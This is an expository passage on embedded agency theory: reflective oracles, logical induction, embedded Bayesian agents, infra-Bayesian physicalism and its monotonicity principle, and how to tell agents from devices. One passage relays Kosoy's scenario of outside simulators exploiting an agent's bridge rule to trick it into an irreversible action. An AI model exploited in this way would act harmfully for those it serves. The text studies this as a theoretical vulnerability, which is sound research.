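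An agent with two options needs only one question. For the two bills, let $10 be worth 1 and $5 be worth 0.5. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{ten}) - u(\text{five}) + 1}{2} = \frac{1 - 0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75,$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above $1/2$. The oracle answers yes, so the agent takes the ten.

This doesn't really solve the five-and-ten problem, though. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a program that computes what each action would cause if it replaced the agent's own decision. The agent that searched for proofs had no such program. The oracle lets agents predict one another without an endless regress, but it doesn't give them a way to work out what would happen if they acted differently.

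When several of these agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, the oracle answers each player's question at random, so each shows heads half the time. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers have to agree on a side of the road, they coordinate because they share an oracle. One oracle leads both to choose the left, and another leads both to choose the right.

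### A grain of truth for every player

These players know one another's programs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer instead studied Bayesian players who must learn how the others behave in a repeated game. They proved that the players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, as long as each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others use (a "grain of truth").

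This condition is hard to meet because the other agents are also choosing their best strategies based on their beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why a designer can't simply add the missing strategies. If Bob's prior leaves out Alice's strategy, adding it changes Bob's beliefs and may change his best strategy. Alice's prior may leave out Bob's new strategy, and adding it may change her best strategy too.

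Some small sets of strategies do contain a best response to each of their members. One such set for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains the strategies "cooperate until round $t$, then defect, but defect forever as soon as anyone defects," for every $t$, including never. A player who is confident that the other will start defecting in round 50 should start in round 49, and this strategy is also in the set. But the set leaves out almost all other strategies, such as those that forgive a single defection.

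A much larger set contains every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable strategies. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this approach in 2016 for players who don't know which game they are playing. According to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, the 2016 paper didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known game. Their 2025 paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, proves one by building a prior that covers the whole set and showing that the set also contains a best strategy for a player with this prior. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies.

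If the players don't know the game, ordinary Bayesian planning may not be enough, because a player can be convinced that experimenting is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which each player acts on a sampled hypothesis for a while before drawing another. For any computable game and any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

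The result for known games is surprising in matching pennies, because a Bayesian player never needs to randomize, but two players who don't randomize can't both predict each other and play well. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that players almost never learn to predict each other after small random shifts in the payoffs, because they randomize only when two actions are exactly equal in value. Wyeth and colleagues reply that such arbitrary shifts aren't possible in their setting, which has only countably many strategies. The oracle also assigns the missing probability of programs that never finish, and it can do this in a way that makes the values exactly equal.

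The players still have to share one oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than anything known for AIXI, and they consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embedded agents. Their main reservation is that this agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program.

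### Beliefs about one's own future beliefs

An agent with limited computing power also has to predict what it will believe after thinking for longer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because a perfect Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If some distant digit of pi is a 7, the Bayesian must be as sure of this as it is that $1 + 1 = 2$.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents is a probability of 0.3. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices don't allow unlimited profits to any trading strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time and that risks only a limited amount. If no fast method predicts the digits of pi, the price of "the $n$th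 digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, because otherwise a simple trader could keep buying or selling such shares at a profit.

A logical inductor can also have beliefs about its own prices. For example, it can price the statement "today's price of this statement is below 80 cents." If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true, so a share pays $1 and buyers profit. If the price is 80 cents or more, the statement is false and sellers profit. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 80 cents. Traders have to adjust their trades smoothly as prices change, so they can't profit from tiny differences on either side of 80 cents.

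*Logical Induction* also shows that these reasoners learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the reasoners don't expect their future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. For example, if a reasoner thinks its probability for a conjecture is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 after another year of computation, its probability today should be about 0.6. If it learned that the later probability would be 0.9, it should move to about 0.9 at once.

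Proof alone can't provide this kind of trust. Suppose a logical system could prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable in the system, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove every statement, including false ones. A logical inductor avoids this problem because its trust is probabilistic.

Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable. But Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical, since it wastes resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. They also say it isn't a decision-making algorithm. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the reward from each bill and always takes the five. Shares in "I take the ten and get 10" and "I take the ten and get 0" then pay nothing, so their prices fall toward zero. The agent's estimate for the ten depends on the ratio of these prices,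 and no trader can profit by correcting it. Random exploration would give traders a reason to correct the ratio, but it would bring back the security guard's problem.

### Predicting one's own actions together with the world

Meulemans and colleagues do propose a way to choose actions. Like joint AIXI, their *embedded Bayesian agent* uses hypotheses, which they call *universes*, that predict both its actions and its observations. For each action, the agent calculates what it would expect to happen if it learned that it was taking that action. It then chooses the action with the best expected outcome.

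This can lead to cooperation with similar agents. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the payoffs from the haggling example (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). If one agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $s$, cooperating is worth $2s$ and defecting is worth $s + 3(1 - s) = 3 - 2s$. The agent therefore cooperates if $s$ is above 0.75, without needing to read the other's code. A prior that favors short programs also gives extra weight to universes with similar agents, because one piece of code can describe several of them. A causal decision theorist would defect, for the same reason that it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

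The agent can use its model of itself to plan with little computation. It looks one step ahead and uses the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. Once the self-model has learned to predict this behavior, the agent effectively looks two steps ahead, then three as the self-model learns to predict the new behavior, and so on. Under additional assumptions, its behavior approaches that of an agent that plans over an infinite future.

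The theory makes two main assumptions. The agent's prior must contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent, and it must give every possible history and action some probability, so that the agent never divides by zero. Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions about the entire future converge to the truth. The first assumption is unusually demanding, because changing the prior can change what the agent does, and therefore which universe is the true one. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy this assumption by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can make predictions about universes whose agents use that same inductor. Both constructions describe ideal agents that have a prior over all computable universes and that no real computer could run.

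Convergence doesn't guarantee that the agent takes the ten. Suppose it faces the two bills every day, and its prior contains three main universes:

| Universe | Prior | What the agent does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.90 | always takes the five | 5 each time |
| Disaster | 0.09 | takes either bill with probability 1/2 | 5 for the five, but nothing ever again after taking a ten |
| Ten | 0.01 | always takes the ten | 10 each time |

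The prior also gives a tiny weight to a universe where everything is random, so no history is impossible. If the agent learned that it was about to take the ten, "Disaster" would have a weight of $0.09 \times 0.5 = 0.045$ and "Ten" a weight of 0.01. It would then expect an average reward of about 1.8 per day, compared with at least 5 if it took the five. It therefore takes the five, which refutes "Ten" and makes "Five" more probable. From then on it takes the five every day and correctly predicts that it will get 5, even if the ten would have paid 10. The prior is odd, but it satisfies both assumptions.

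### Leaving one's own behavior open

In the infra-Bayesian proposal, the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own future behavior. Its credal set allows any actions and restricts only what follows from them. For the two bills, the set contains every distribution under which taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 10. This belief remains true whatever the agent does, so even a robot that always defies predictions can hold it. None of the agent's hypotheses needs to describe its own program.

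The agent compares policies as it did in Newcomb's problem, giving the highest possible reward to any history that contradicts its policy. If $10 is worth 1, the worst case is 0.5 for taking the five and 1 for taking the ten, so the agent takes the ten. The agent that searched for proofs judged the ten worthless because it could prove that it wouldn't take the ten. An infra-Bayesian agent that was certain of taking the five would instead rate the ten as highly as possible.

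As with reflective oracles, this answer depends on already knowing that the ten pays 10. An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn this if its list contains the law "the ten always pays 10" and is learnable. An agent that took only the five would have high regret under this law, so a policy with low regret has to try the ten. A law like "Disaster" could make the list unlearnable, since the ten might then be a trap. An ordinary computer can handle a few simple laws but can't run the general algorithms. Laws about actions and observations don't specify where in the physical world the agent's program runs, a question that infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses.

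An agent that leaves its behavior open can't use what it knows about its habits. Suppose the robot can pay 0.2 today for a ticket that pays 1 if the robot hands it in tomorrow. If the robot can plan both days together, the policy "buy the ticket and hand it in" guarantees 0.8. But if tomorrow's decisions are too complicated to plan today, the worst case is that the robot never hands in the ticket, so it doesn't buy one. An embedded Bayesian agent that expects to hand in the ticket with probability 0.95 values the purchase at 0.75 and buys it. The infra-Bayesian robot could add the law "I hand in at least 95% of my tickets," but it would then have an incentive to keep a ticket just to contradict the law.

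## Can an agent work out which computations the universe runs?

The robot's laws so far all describe what it does and sees. A theory of physics instead describes particles and fields, and has no terms for "I pull the left lever" or "I see a token drop." Before the robot can test such a theory or plan with it, it has to find itself in the world the theory describes. This is the problem of *naturalized induction*, or how an agent can learn about the world when the agent and its evidence are physical processes in that world.

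The obvious solution is to add a *bridge rule*, which translates physical states into the agent's observations and its actions into physical events. For the robot, the rule would specify which atoms make up its camera, how their states correspond to pixels, and how motor signals move its arm.

Bridge rules are arbitrary because evidence can only test a theory and its bridge rule together. Suppose the robot sees a lamp that seems to go on and off at alternate steps. One explanation is that the lamp alternates and a lit lamp looks bright. Another is that the lamp never changes but looks bright at odd steps and dark at even ones. A preference for short hypotheses favors the first, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a simpler theory against a simpler bridge rule.

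Kosoy and Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that bridge rules also distort an agent's beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera and all the pixels turn black. The robot might consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until every pixel is black, when a constant of nature changes. If this exception adds only 20 bits to the usual hypothesis, a simplicity prior gives the new hypothesis about a millionth as much weight, and nothing the robot saw before the towel counts against it. But a physical theory with the same exception would have to describe this particular camera, which might take thousands of bits.

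In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes how intelligent beings in another universe could deceive the robot. They could simulate its life and write its observations somewhere that is easy to describe, such as the spins of a few particles. If this makes the bridge rule 100 bits shorter than the rule for the robot's real camera, the robot will consider the simulation $2^{100}$ times as likely. The simulators could then change what it expects to see at a critical moment to trick it into doing something irreversible.

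The bound for Solomonoff's predictor limits how much a long bridge rule adds to the total logarithmic loss, so one could reply that the rule's length is not a serious problem. Kosoy and Appel answer that acting can be much harder than predicting, as when a game gives a reward only for the right password and the agent may have to try almost every combination. The bound also doesn't help against the simulators, who predict correctly until a prediction matters and then predict wrongly.

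### A joint belief about programs and physics

Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces the bridge rule with a search for places in the physical world where the agent's own program runs. The agent knows its program, but the search also requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program.

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all ways to assign an output to every program. For example, one member of $\Gamma$ might assign 0 to a certain program, and another might assign it 1. (Programs that never stop also get an output, which is harmless because the agent never sees it.) Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible states of the physical universe, where a state can include its whole history. Each hypothesis may use its own $\Phi$, so one can describe the world as atoms and another as tennis balls.

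A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about both. It is a closed, convex set of measures on $\Gamma \times \Phi$. Each measure has a total probability of at most 1, and at least one has a total of exactly 1. The set also contains every measure smaller than one of its members. As in the 2025 version of Newcomb's problem, missing probability counts as the highest possible reward, 1.

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one physical fact, the digit on a slip of paper. The robot has no belief about the output, and it considers two hypotheses. Under "Copy," the slip always shows the program's output. Under "Fixed," the slip shows 0 whatever the program outputs.

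Under Copy, a different output would mean a different slip, so the universe must contain something that works out the output. Under Fixed, the physical world would look the same whatever the output, and the robot has no reason to think that anything runs the program. The *bridge transform* turns this comparison into a general definition of running a program. It takes each pair of an output and a physical state and adds a set $\alpha$ of the outputs that the physical facts leave open. The universe runs the program if $\alpha$ contains only the actual output, and doesn't if $\alpha = \{0,1\}$.

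Formally, the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ contains a measure $\theta$ on triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $y \in \Gamma$, $\alpha \subseteq \Gamma$ and $x \in \Phi$, if and only if:

1. $\theta$ gives positive probability only to triples with $y \in \alpha$, since the facts can't rule out the truth.
2. For every function $s: \Gamma \to \Gamma$, replacing each $y$ with $s(y)$, discarding the triples in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignoring $\alpha$ gives a measure in $\Theta$.

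The second condition means that if the physical facts do not determine an output, the hypothesis must still allow the result of changing only that output.

Suppose that under Copy a measure gives positive probability to the triple $(0, \{0,1\}, 0)$, in which the output is 0, the program doesn't run and the slip shows 0. Let $s$ change 0 to 1. Since 1 is in $\alpha$, the triple is kept and becomes the pair $(1, 0)$, where the output is 1 but the slip shows 0. Copy rules out this pair, so the triple must have probability zero. The triple $(0, \{0\}, 0)$ doesn't cause this problem, because the same change takes the output outside $\alpha$ and the triple is discarded. The same reasoning applies to an output of 1, so under Copy the program certainly runs.

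Under Fixed, changing the output in $(0, \{0,1\}, 0)$ also gives the pair $(1, 0)$, but Fixed allows this pair, so the program need not run. It still might run, because the second condition doesn't exclude $(0, \{0\}, 0)$ either.

In an intermediate case, the slip shows the correct output with probability 0.9, which is equivalent to copying the output with probability 0.8 and otherwise showing the result of a fair coin toss. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such cases, the largest possible probability that the program doesn't run is the overlap between the two distributions over physical states, one for each output. Here the overlap is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, so the program runs with probability at least 0.8.

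### Why ordinary probabilities don't work

Now suppose the robot is certain that the output is 0, and the slip still shows 0 whatever the output is. Changing the output in $(0, \{0,1\}, 0)$ again gives the pair $(1, 0)$, but this hypothesis assigns that pair probability zero. The program therefore counts as running, although nothing in the physical world depends on it.

A less confident robot has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it gives an output of 0 the precise probability $p$, and let $u$ be the probability that a measure in the transform gives to "the program doesn't run." A function $s$ that changes every output to 0 moves all of $u$ to that output, so $u$ can't exceed $p$. By the same argument, using a function that changes every output to 1, $u$ can't exceed $1 - p$ either.

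| Belief about the output | What the slip shows | Smallest probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The output | 1 |
| None | The output, 90% of the time | 0.8 |
| None | Always 0 | 0 |
| 0 with probability 0.5 | Always 0 | 0.5 |
| Certainly 0 | Always 0 | 1 |

If a program had 1,000 equally likely outputs, the probability that physics leaves its output entirely open could be at most 0.001. Nearly every program therefore counts as running if the agent has precise beliefs. In Kosoy's example, if you already know what $2 + 2$ equals, every universe seems to run the calculation. The theory therefore requires Knightian uncertainty about the outputs of programs, including the agent's own.

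This makes it doubtful that "the universe runs this program" is an objective fact, since whether it holds depends on what the hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy and Appel raise this worry and reply that an agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned that the output is 0, its memory is a physical record of the output. But they don't prove that agents with different knowledge will eventually agree about which programs run, and they list this as a question for future research.

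### How the agent finds itself

Let $G$ be the robot's own program, which takes a history and returns an action. The robot can obtain the text of $G$ the way a quine obtains its own text. $G(\text{red})$ is the action the robot takes after seeing a red lamp. If the physical world would look different depending on whether $G(\text{red})$ is "left" or "right," then the universe runs $G$ on that input. In that case, the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see a red lamp, and no one has to write a rule about cameras and pixels to get this prediction.

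A hypothesis may also imply that $G$ never runs. The robot can then ignore that hypothesis, because all its policies have the same value under it. So if a theory such as evolution explains why a physicalist agent exists, the agent can count that in the theory's favor. AIXI can't do this because it takes its own existence for granted.

The theory doesn't count copies. Either the universe runs $G$ on a history or it doesn't, and a second computer running $G$ on the same history makes no difference. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy defends this by arguing that there is no clear point at which two copies become one. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies of a program, but it is less clear whether the same is true of two servers side by side, or of a single machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors. The universe can still run $G$ on both "red" and "green," in which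 case the robot sees each color in a different branch.

Rewards also depend on computations, through a function $R(y, \alpha)$ of what programs output and which of these outputs are physical facts. A selfish robot wants the universe to run $G$ on pleasant histories. A robot that wants paperclips has to choose a theory of physics in which paperclips are well defined, and then wants the universe to run simulations of worlds that contain many of them. It values a simulated paperclip as much as any other. This means the robot can keep its goals if it discovers that matter is made of something unexpected, though some people will find it absurd to value simulated paperclips this way.

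To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis $\Theta_i$, finds the worst case, and averages the results using the prior weights $\zeta_i$:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\theta \in \mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)} \Big( \sum_{(y,\alpha) \in C_\pi} \theta(y,\alpha)\, R(y,\alpha) + 1 - \theta(C_\pi) \Big).$$

Here $C_\pi$ is the set of pairs $(y, \alpha)$ in which $G$ behaves as $\pi$ requires. Every other pair contradicts the policy and gets a reward of 1.

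The agent has to apply the transform to each hypothesis before averaging them. Suppose one hypothesis says that the slip shows the program's output, and another says that it shows the opposite. The program runs under both. But if the agent first averaged them equally without keeping track of which was which, the slip could be a fair coin toss whatever the output, and the program would no longer have to run.

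Suppose a token drops if the robot pulls left but not if it pulls right, and the robot wants to see a token. If its policy is to pull left, the physical world depends on what $G$ does after the history "left, token." The universe must therefore run $G$ on that history, so the policy has a value of 1. If its policy is to pull right, the universe runs $G$ on "right, no token." It might also simulate $G$ on "left, token" somewhere else, but in the worst case it doesn't, so the policy has a value of 0.

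Kosoy and Appel prove that this agreement with ordinary planning holds for every causal law, as long as nothing simulates the agent on histories that don't happen. The agreement can fail when a predictor simulates the agent, because a selfish physicalist treats the simulated experience as its own.

Someone could start a copy of the robot with false memories. If the robot took responsibility for what this copy does, it could never rely on its own memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore define $C_\pi$ so that $G$ has to follow the policy only on histories that the universe has run from the beginning, with the actions that $G$ actually chose. Sleep doesn't interrupt such a history, since the next observation follows the last one. They call this definition tentative and have no regret bounds to support it, although Kosoy expects that if a free experiment can reveal which hypothesis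 is true, the agent will do as well as if it had known from the start.

### The monotonicity principle

Under Fixed, the robot couldn't rule out that the universe runs the program. It can't rule this out under any other hypothesis either, because any description of the world might leave something out. For example, a drawer could hold a second slip that shows the program's output. Adding the drawer to the description can reveal that more programs run, but never that fewer do. However detailed the robot's physics is, there might always be a finer level at which more programs run.

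A maximin agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't rule out. If it dislikes a program, the worst case is always that the universe runs it, so nothing the agent does can improve matters. This leads to the *monotonicity principle*: for given outputs, additional programs run by the universe can never lower the agent's reward.

If a designer ignores the principle and writes down some other reward function, the agent behaves as if each situation were only as good as the worst situation that adds further programs to it. Suppose there are two programs, one that amounts to a happy life and one that amounts to a life of suffering:

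| What the universe runs | Designer's reward | Reward that guides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| Suffering life only | 0 | 0 |
| Happy life only | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

This agent won't give up even 0.01 to prevent the life of suffering. It also considers an empty universe as bad as one that contains only suffering.

The agent can still prefer one life to another. If the same person could be either happy or miserable, the designer could set the reward to 1 if the happy life occurs, whether or not the miserable one also does, 0.2 if only the miserable life occurs, and 0 if neither does. The agent would then work to replace misery with happiness. But it can't prefer no life to a miserable one, or count a separate miserable world as bad. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and extra copies never lower the reward. In Kosoy and Appel's version,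 the copy with the best life determines the reward, so a robot with one copy at 0.9 and another at 0.1 gets 0.9.

Kosoy and Appel list several possible responses. Humans might not be physicalists in their sense, since people took centuries to stop treating the human mind as special. The theory might be wrong. An agent that appears to prefer death might give some probability to an afterlife. Or one could accept the principle. They also argue that an AI system with monotonic goals would seldom make a serious mistake in practice, because it would do so only if it had to choose between total destruction and something even worse, or if it created several separate worlds, some of them bad. Their example of the second case is a system serving several users, which could make a separate world for each, including worlds that other users would consider atrocious.

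This defense seems too optimistic. The agent in the table fails when it has to choose whether to prevent suffering that doesn't affect anyone else. That is an ordinary choice, and it can arise without the world ending.

In a review added to Kosoy and Appel's post about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. Kosoy had made little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new ones, and still considered it the best guess about naturalized induction. A reader replied that evolution may have made people averse to intense suffering as a crude way to keep them alive, and that the occasional preference for not existing may be a side effect. This might explain the preference, but it isn't a reason to give it up.

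### Removing the principle

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents the theory without the monotonicity principle. To remove the principle, Kosoy changes what counts as a hypothesis. The agent's beliefs about which programs run no longer have to allow for extra programs. They only have to remain valid under the substitutions in the second condition of the bridge transform. Roughly, this means that if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too, and that logically equivalent programs run together.

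Kosoy uses a *conservative* bridge transform to derive such beliefs from a physical theory. It starts with the measures in the original transform under which as little as possible runs, and adds whatever the substitutions require. A program then runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The program still runs under Copy but now definitely doesn't under Fixed, so the robot can prefer a Fixed world to a Copy world because it dislikes the program. The agent would act on the designer's rewards in the table as written.

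Under the conservative transform, a rough description of the world may no longer be safe to rely on. Suppose Fixed is true of the slip on the table, but the slip in the drawer shows the program's output. Under the original transform, the robot that knows only about the table concludes that the program may or may not run, and finding the drawer narrows this down. Under the conservative transform, the robot wrongly concludes that the program doesn't run. If the robot earns 1 when the program doesn't run and 0 otherwise, it expects 1 and gets 0.

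Kosoy and Appel considered a similar workaround in 2021, but for this reason they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects a real limit, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that one isn't. The new version lets the agent care about programs that don't run, but its beliefs about them depend on its hypotheses being complete enough.

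### What could such an agent learn?

An agent in a physical world may face traps, so no policy can be sure of learning which physical hypothesis is true without risking disaster. Kosoy, who now calls the theory *formal computational realism*, proposes that the agent instead learn about mathematics, meaning the outputs of programs that stop, because mistakes in a calculation don't have to be fatal.

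The proposed agent has three parts. A *simulator* runs any program on request. A *learner* chooses which programs to run, studies the results, and then writes a program for a *controller*, which interacts with the outside world. The agent receives no outside observations during the learner's training.

Suppose, as in Hutter's example, that one direction leads to heaven and the other to hell. Suppose also that, under the robot's prior over physics, heaven is on the left if a certain program outputs 0 and on the right if it outputs 1. The learner can run the program first and then tell the controller which way to go. If no program determines where heaven is, the learner can only follow the prior, and an unlucky guess doesn't count toward its regret.

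For each length of training $\tau$, let $V^*_\tau$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve at that point if a hypothesis $\Theta$ about mathematics is true, and let $V_\tau$ be the value that the agent achieves. Kosoy's condition, stated for rewards, is

$$\sum_{\tau < N} (V^*_\tau - V_\tau) \;\le\; \varepsilon(\Theta, N) \sum_{\tau < N} \bar P_\tau,$$

where $\bar P_\tau$ is the upper probability that a copy of the agent exists and has followed its policy up to that point, and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. The factor $\bar P_\tau$ prevents an agent that probably doesn't exist from getting a good score just because its choices rarely matter.

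The learner sometimes has to choose programs at random. Suppose it wants to know what fraction of a million programs output 1 and has time to run only 1,000. If it picked them by a fixed rule, Murphy could make their outputs unrepresentative of the rest. Random sampling prevents this, so the value in Kosoy's condition allows for small differences between a randomized policy and a better one.

The proposal doesn't account for the side effects of calculation. If heat from the processor can jam the left lever, as it could for the robot at the start, a long simulation might do more harm than its result is worth. Simulating a suffering person might also be bad in itself, by the theory's own standard of what matters, but the condition doesn't include this harm. Kosoy accepts this omission because an agent that worried about every side effect couldn't experiment freely enough to learn.

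The condition defines successful learning but does not provide an algorithm that meets it. It is also weaker than what naturalized induction seemed to require. A successful learner would come close to the best plan for its prior over physical universes, but the condition does not correct a bad prior.

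## What distinguishes an agent from a system that is not one?

A physicalist agent can use the bridge transform to look for other programs that the universe runs. Kosoy would like an AI system to find its user this way and then help that person. But most programs have no goals that anyone could help with, so the system also needs a way to recognize agents.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency roughly as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Applying this definition raises two questions that are easy to confuse: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and whether the system inside that boundary is an agent. For example, a stone has a clear surface but no goals, while a firm has goals but it is hard to say whether its contractors are part of it.

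Three examples are useful for both questions: a falling stone, a thermostat that turns on a heater when the room is colder than its setting, and a chess program.

### Where does a thermostat end?

Suppose the temperature of the room affects the thermostat's sensor, the sensor affects a switch inside, the switch determines the signal to the heater, and the signal affects the later temperature:

$$\text{room} \to \text{sensor} \to \text{switch} \to \text{signal} \to \text{later room}.$$

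Each step involves some random error. If you know the sensor reading and the signal, then learning the temperature of the room tells you nothing more about the switch:

$$P(\text{switch} \mid \text{sensor, signal, room, later room}) = P(\text{switch} \mid \text{sensor, signal}).$$

The sensor and the signal form a *Markov blanket* for the switch, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the switch statistically independent of everything else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for probabilistic networks. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of cells, brains and whole organisms. In his account, the environment affects the system through its senses, and the system affects the environment through its actions.

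Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this confuses two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a property of a statistical model that identifies which variables the modeler can ignore, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. The mathematics covers only Pearl blankets, and arguing that a blanket in a model is also a boundary in nature requires further philosophical assumptions.

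The thermostat example supports the objection. If the modeler leaves out the sensor and draws an arrow straight from the room to the switch, the room's temperature becomes part of the blanket, even though the thermostat itself hasn't changed. Markov blankets also don't distinguish agents from other systems. The temperature at the center of a stone depends on the surrounding air only through the stone's outer layers, so these layers are a Markov blanket too.

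Abel and colleagues give an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can be part of the agent or just another object. Similarly, one could count a learning program's whole neural network as the agent, or only the last few layers, with the earlier ones as part of the environment that supplies its observations. Even the best policy can depend on this choice. For example, if a chess program reads its first moves from a file, those moves are its own decisions only if the file counts as part of the agent. Otherwise, the program is following advice.

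### A matrix of options

Scott Garrabrant, one of the writers of "Embedded Agency," proposed *Cartesian frames* in 2020 to describe a single world with many possible boundaries. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. For the thermostat, we can write this function as a matrix:

| | Cold day | Mild day |
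|---|---|---|
| Always heat | cold, heater on | mild, heater on |
| Never heat | cold, heater off | mild, heater off |
| Heat if cold | cold, heater on | mild, heater off |
| Heat if mild | cold, heater off | mild, heater on |

We can derive inputs and outputs from the matrix, even though the frame doesn't list them. The agent *controls* a fact if one row makes it true and another makes it false, whatever the environment does. Suppose the room is comfortable when the heater is on during a cold day or off during a mild one. The third row always makes the room comfortable and the fourth never does, so the thermostat controls comfort. It doesn't control the weather, because every row contains both a cold day and a mild one.

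The agent *observes* a fact if its choice can depend on whether the fact is true. More exactly, for any two rows there must be a third that matches the first row when the fact is true and the second row when it is false. The thermostat observes the weather in this sense. Deleting the last two rows leaves a switch that someone sets in advance, which neither observes the weather nor controls comfort.

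No fact can be both observed and controlled. If the thermostat could both observe and control whether the heater was on, one of its rows would turn the heater on exactly when the heater was off. The same contradiction arises with the robot that always does the opposite of the prediction on its card.

We can't use the matrix to determine whether the thermostat is an agent, because someone has to decide what the thermostat's options are. One could write a matrix for the stone with the rows "fall" and "hover," and according to that matrix the stone would control whether it reaches the ground. We need an answer to the second question before we can object that the stone can't choose to hover.

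### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in calling something an agent when it is useful to treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible. He calls this the *intentional stance* and distinguishes it from two other ways of predicting things. With the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to whatever the thing is made of. With the *design stance*, we assume it works as its designer intended.

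*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies this to examples like ours. Newton's laws directly predict that a stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The paper also considers the neural network that suggested moves in the go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A chess program is similar.

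Goals are too easy to attribute to a system. Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. A useful test therefore has to specify when goals explain a system's behavior better than the alternatives do.

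### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues treat this as a problem for Bayes' rule. A *device* hypothesis gives the probability of each output directly, as a function of the history. An *agent* hypothesis consists of a utility function and a chance $\epsilon$ of choosing an action that isn't optimal for it. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the device hypotheses give to the observed behavior, and $M_g$ the average for the agent hypotheses. If the two kinds of explanation are equally likely at first, then

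$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Suppose the thermostat takes ten cold readings and ten warm ones, and always responds correctly. A device hypothesis specifies a chance of heating for each kind of reading. If all chances are equally likely at first, the probability of ten identical responses to cold readings is 1/11. The same is true for the warm readings, so $M_d = 1/121$. Under an agent hypothesis with the right goal and an unknown $\epsilon$, the probability of 20 correct choices is 1/21. Suppose the observer considers three goals equally likely: near the setting, as hot as possible, and as cold as possible. The last two fit so badly that they add almost nothing to $M_g$, which is therefore about a third of 1/21, or 1/63. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 0.66. If the observer starts with ten equally likely goals and the other nine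 fit badly, the probability is 0.37.

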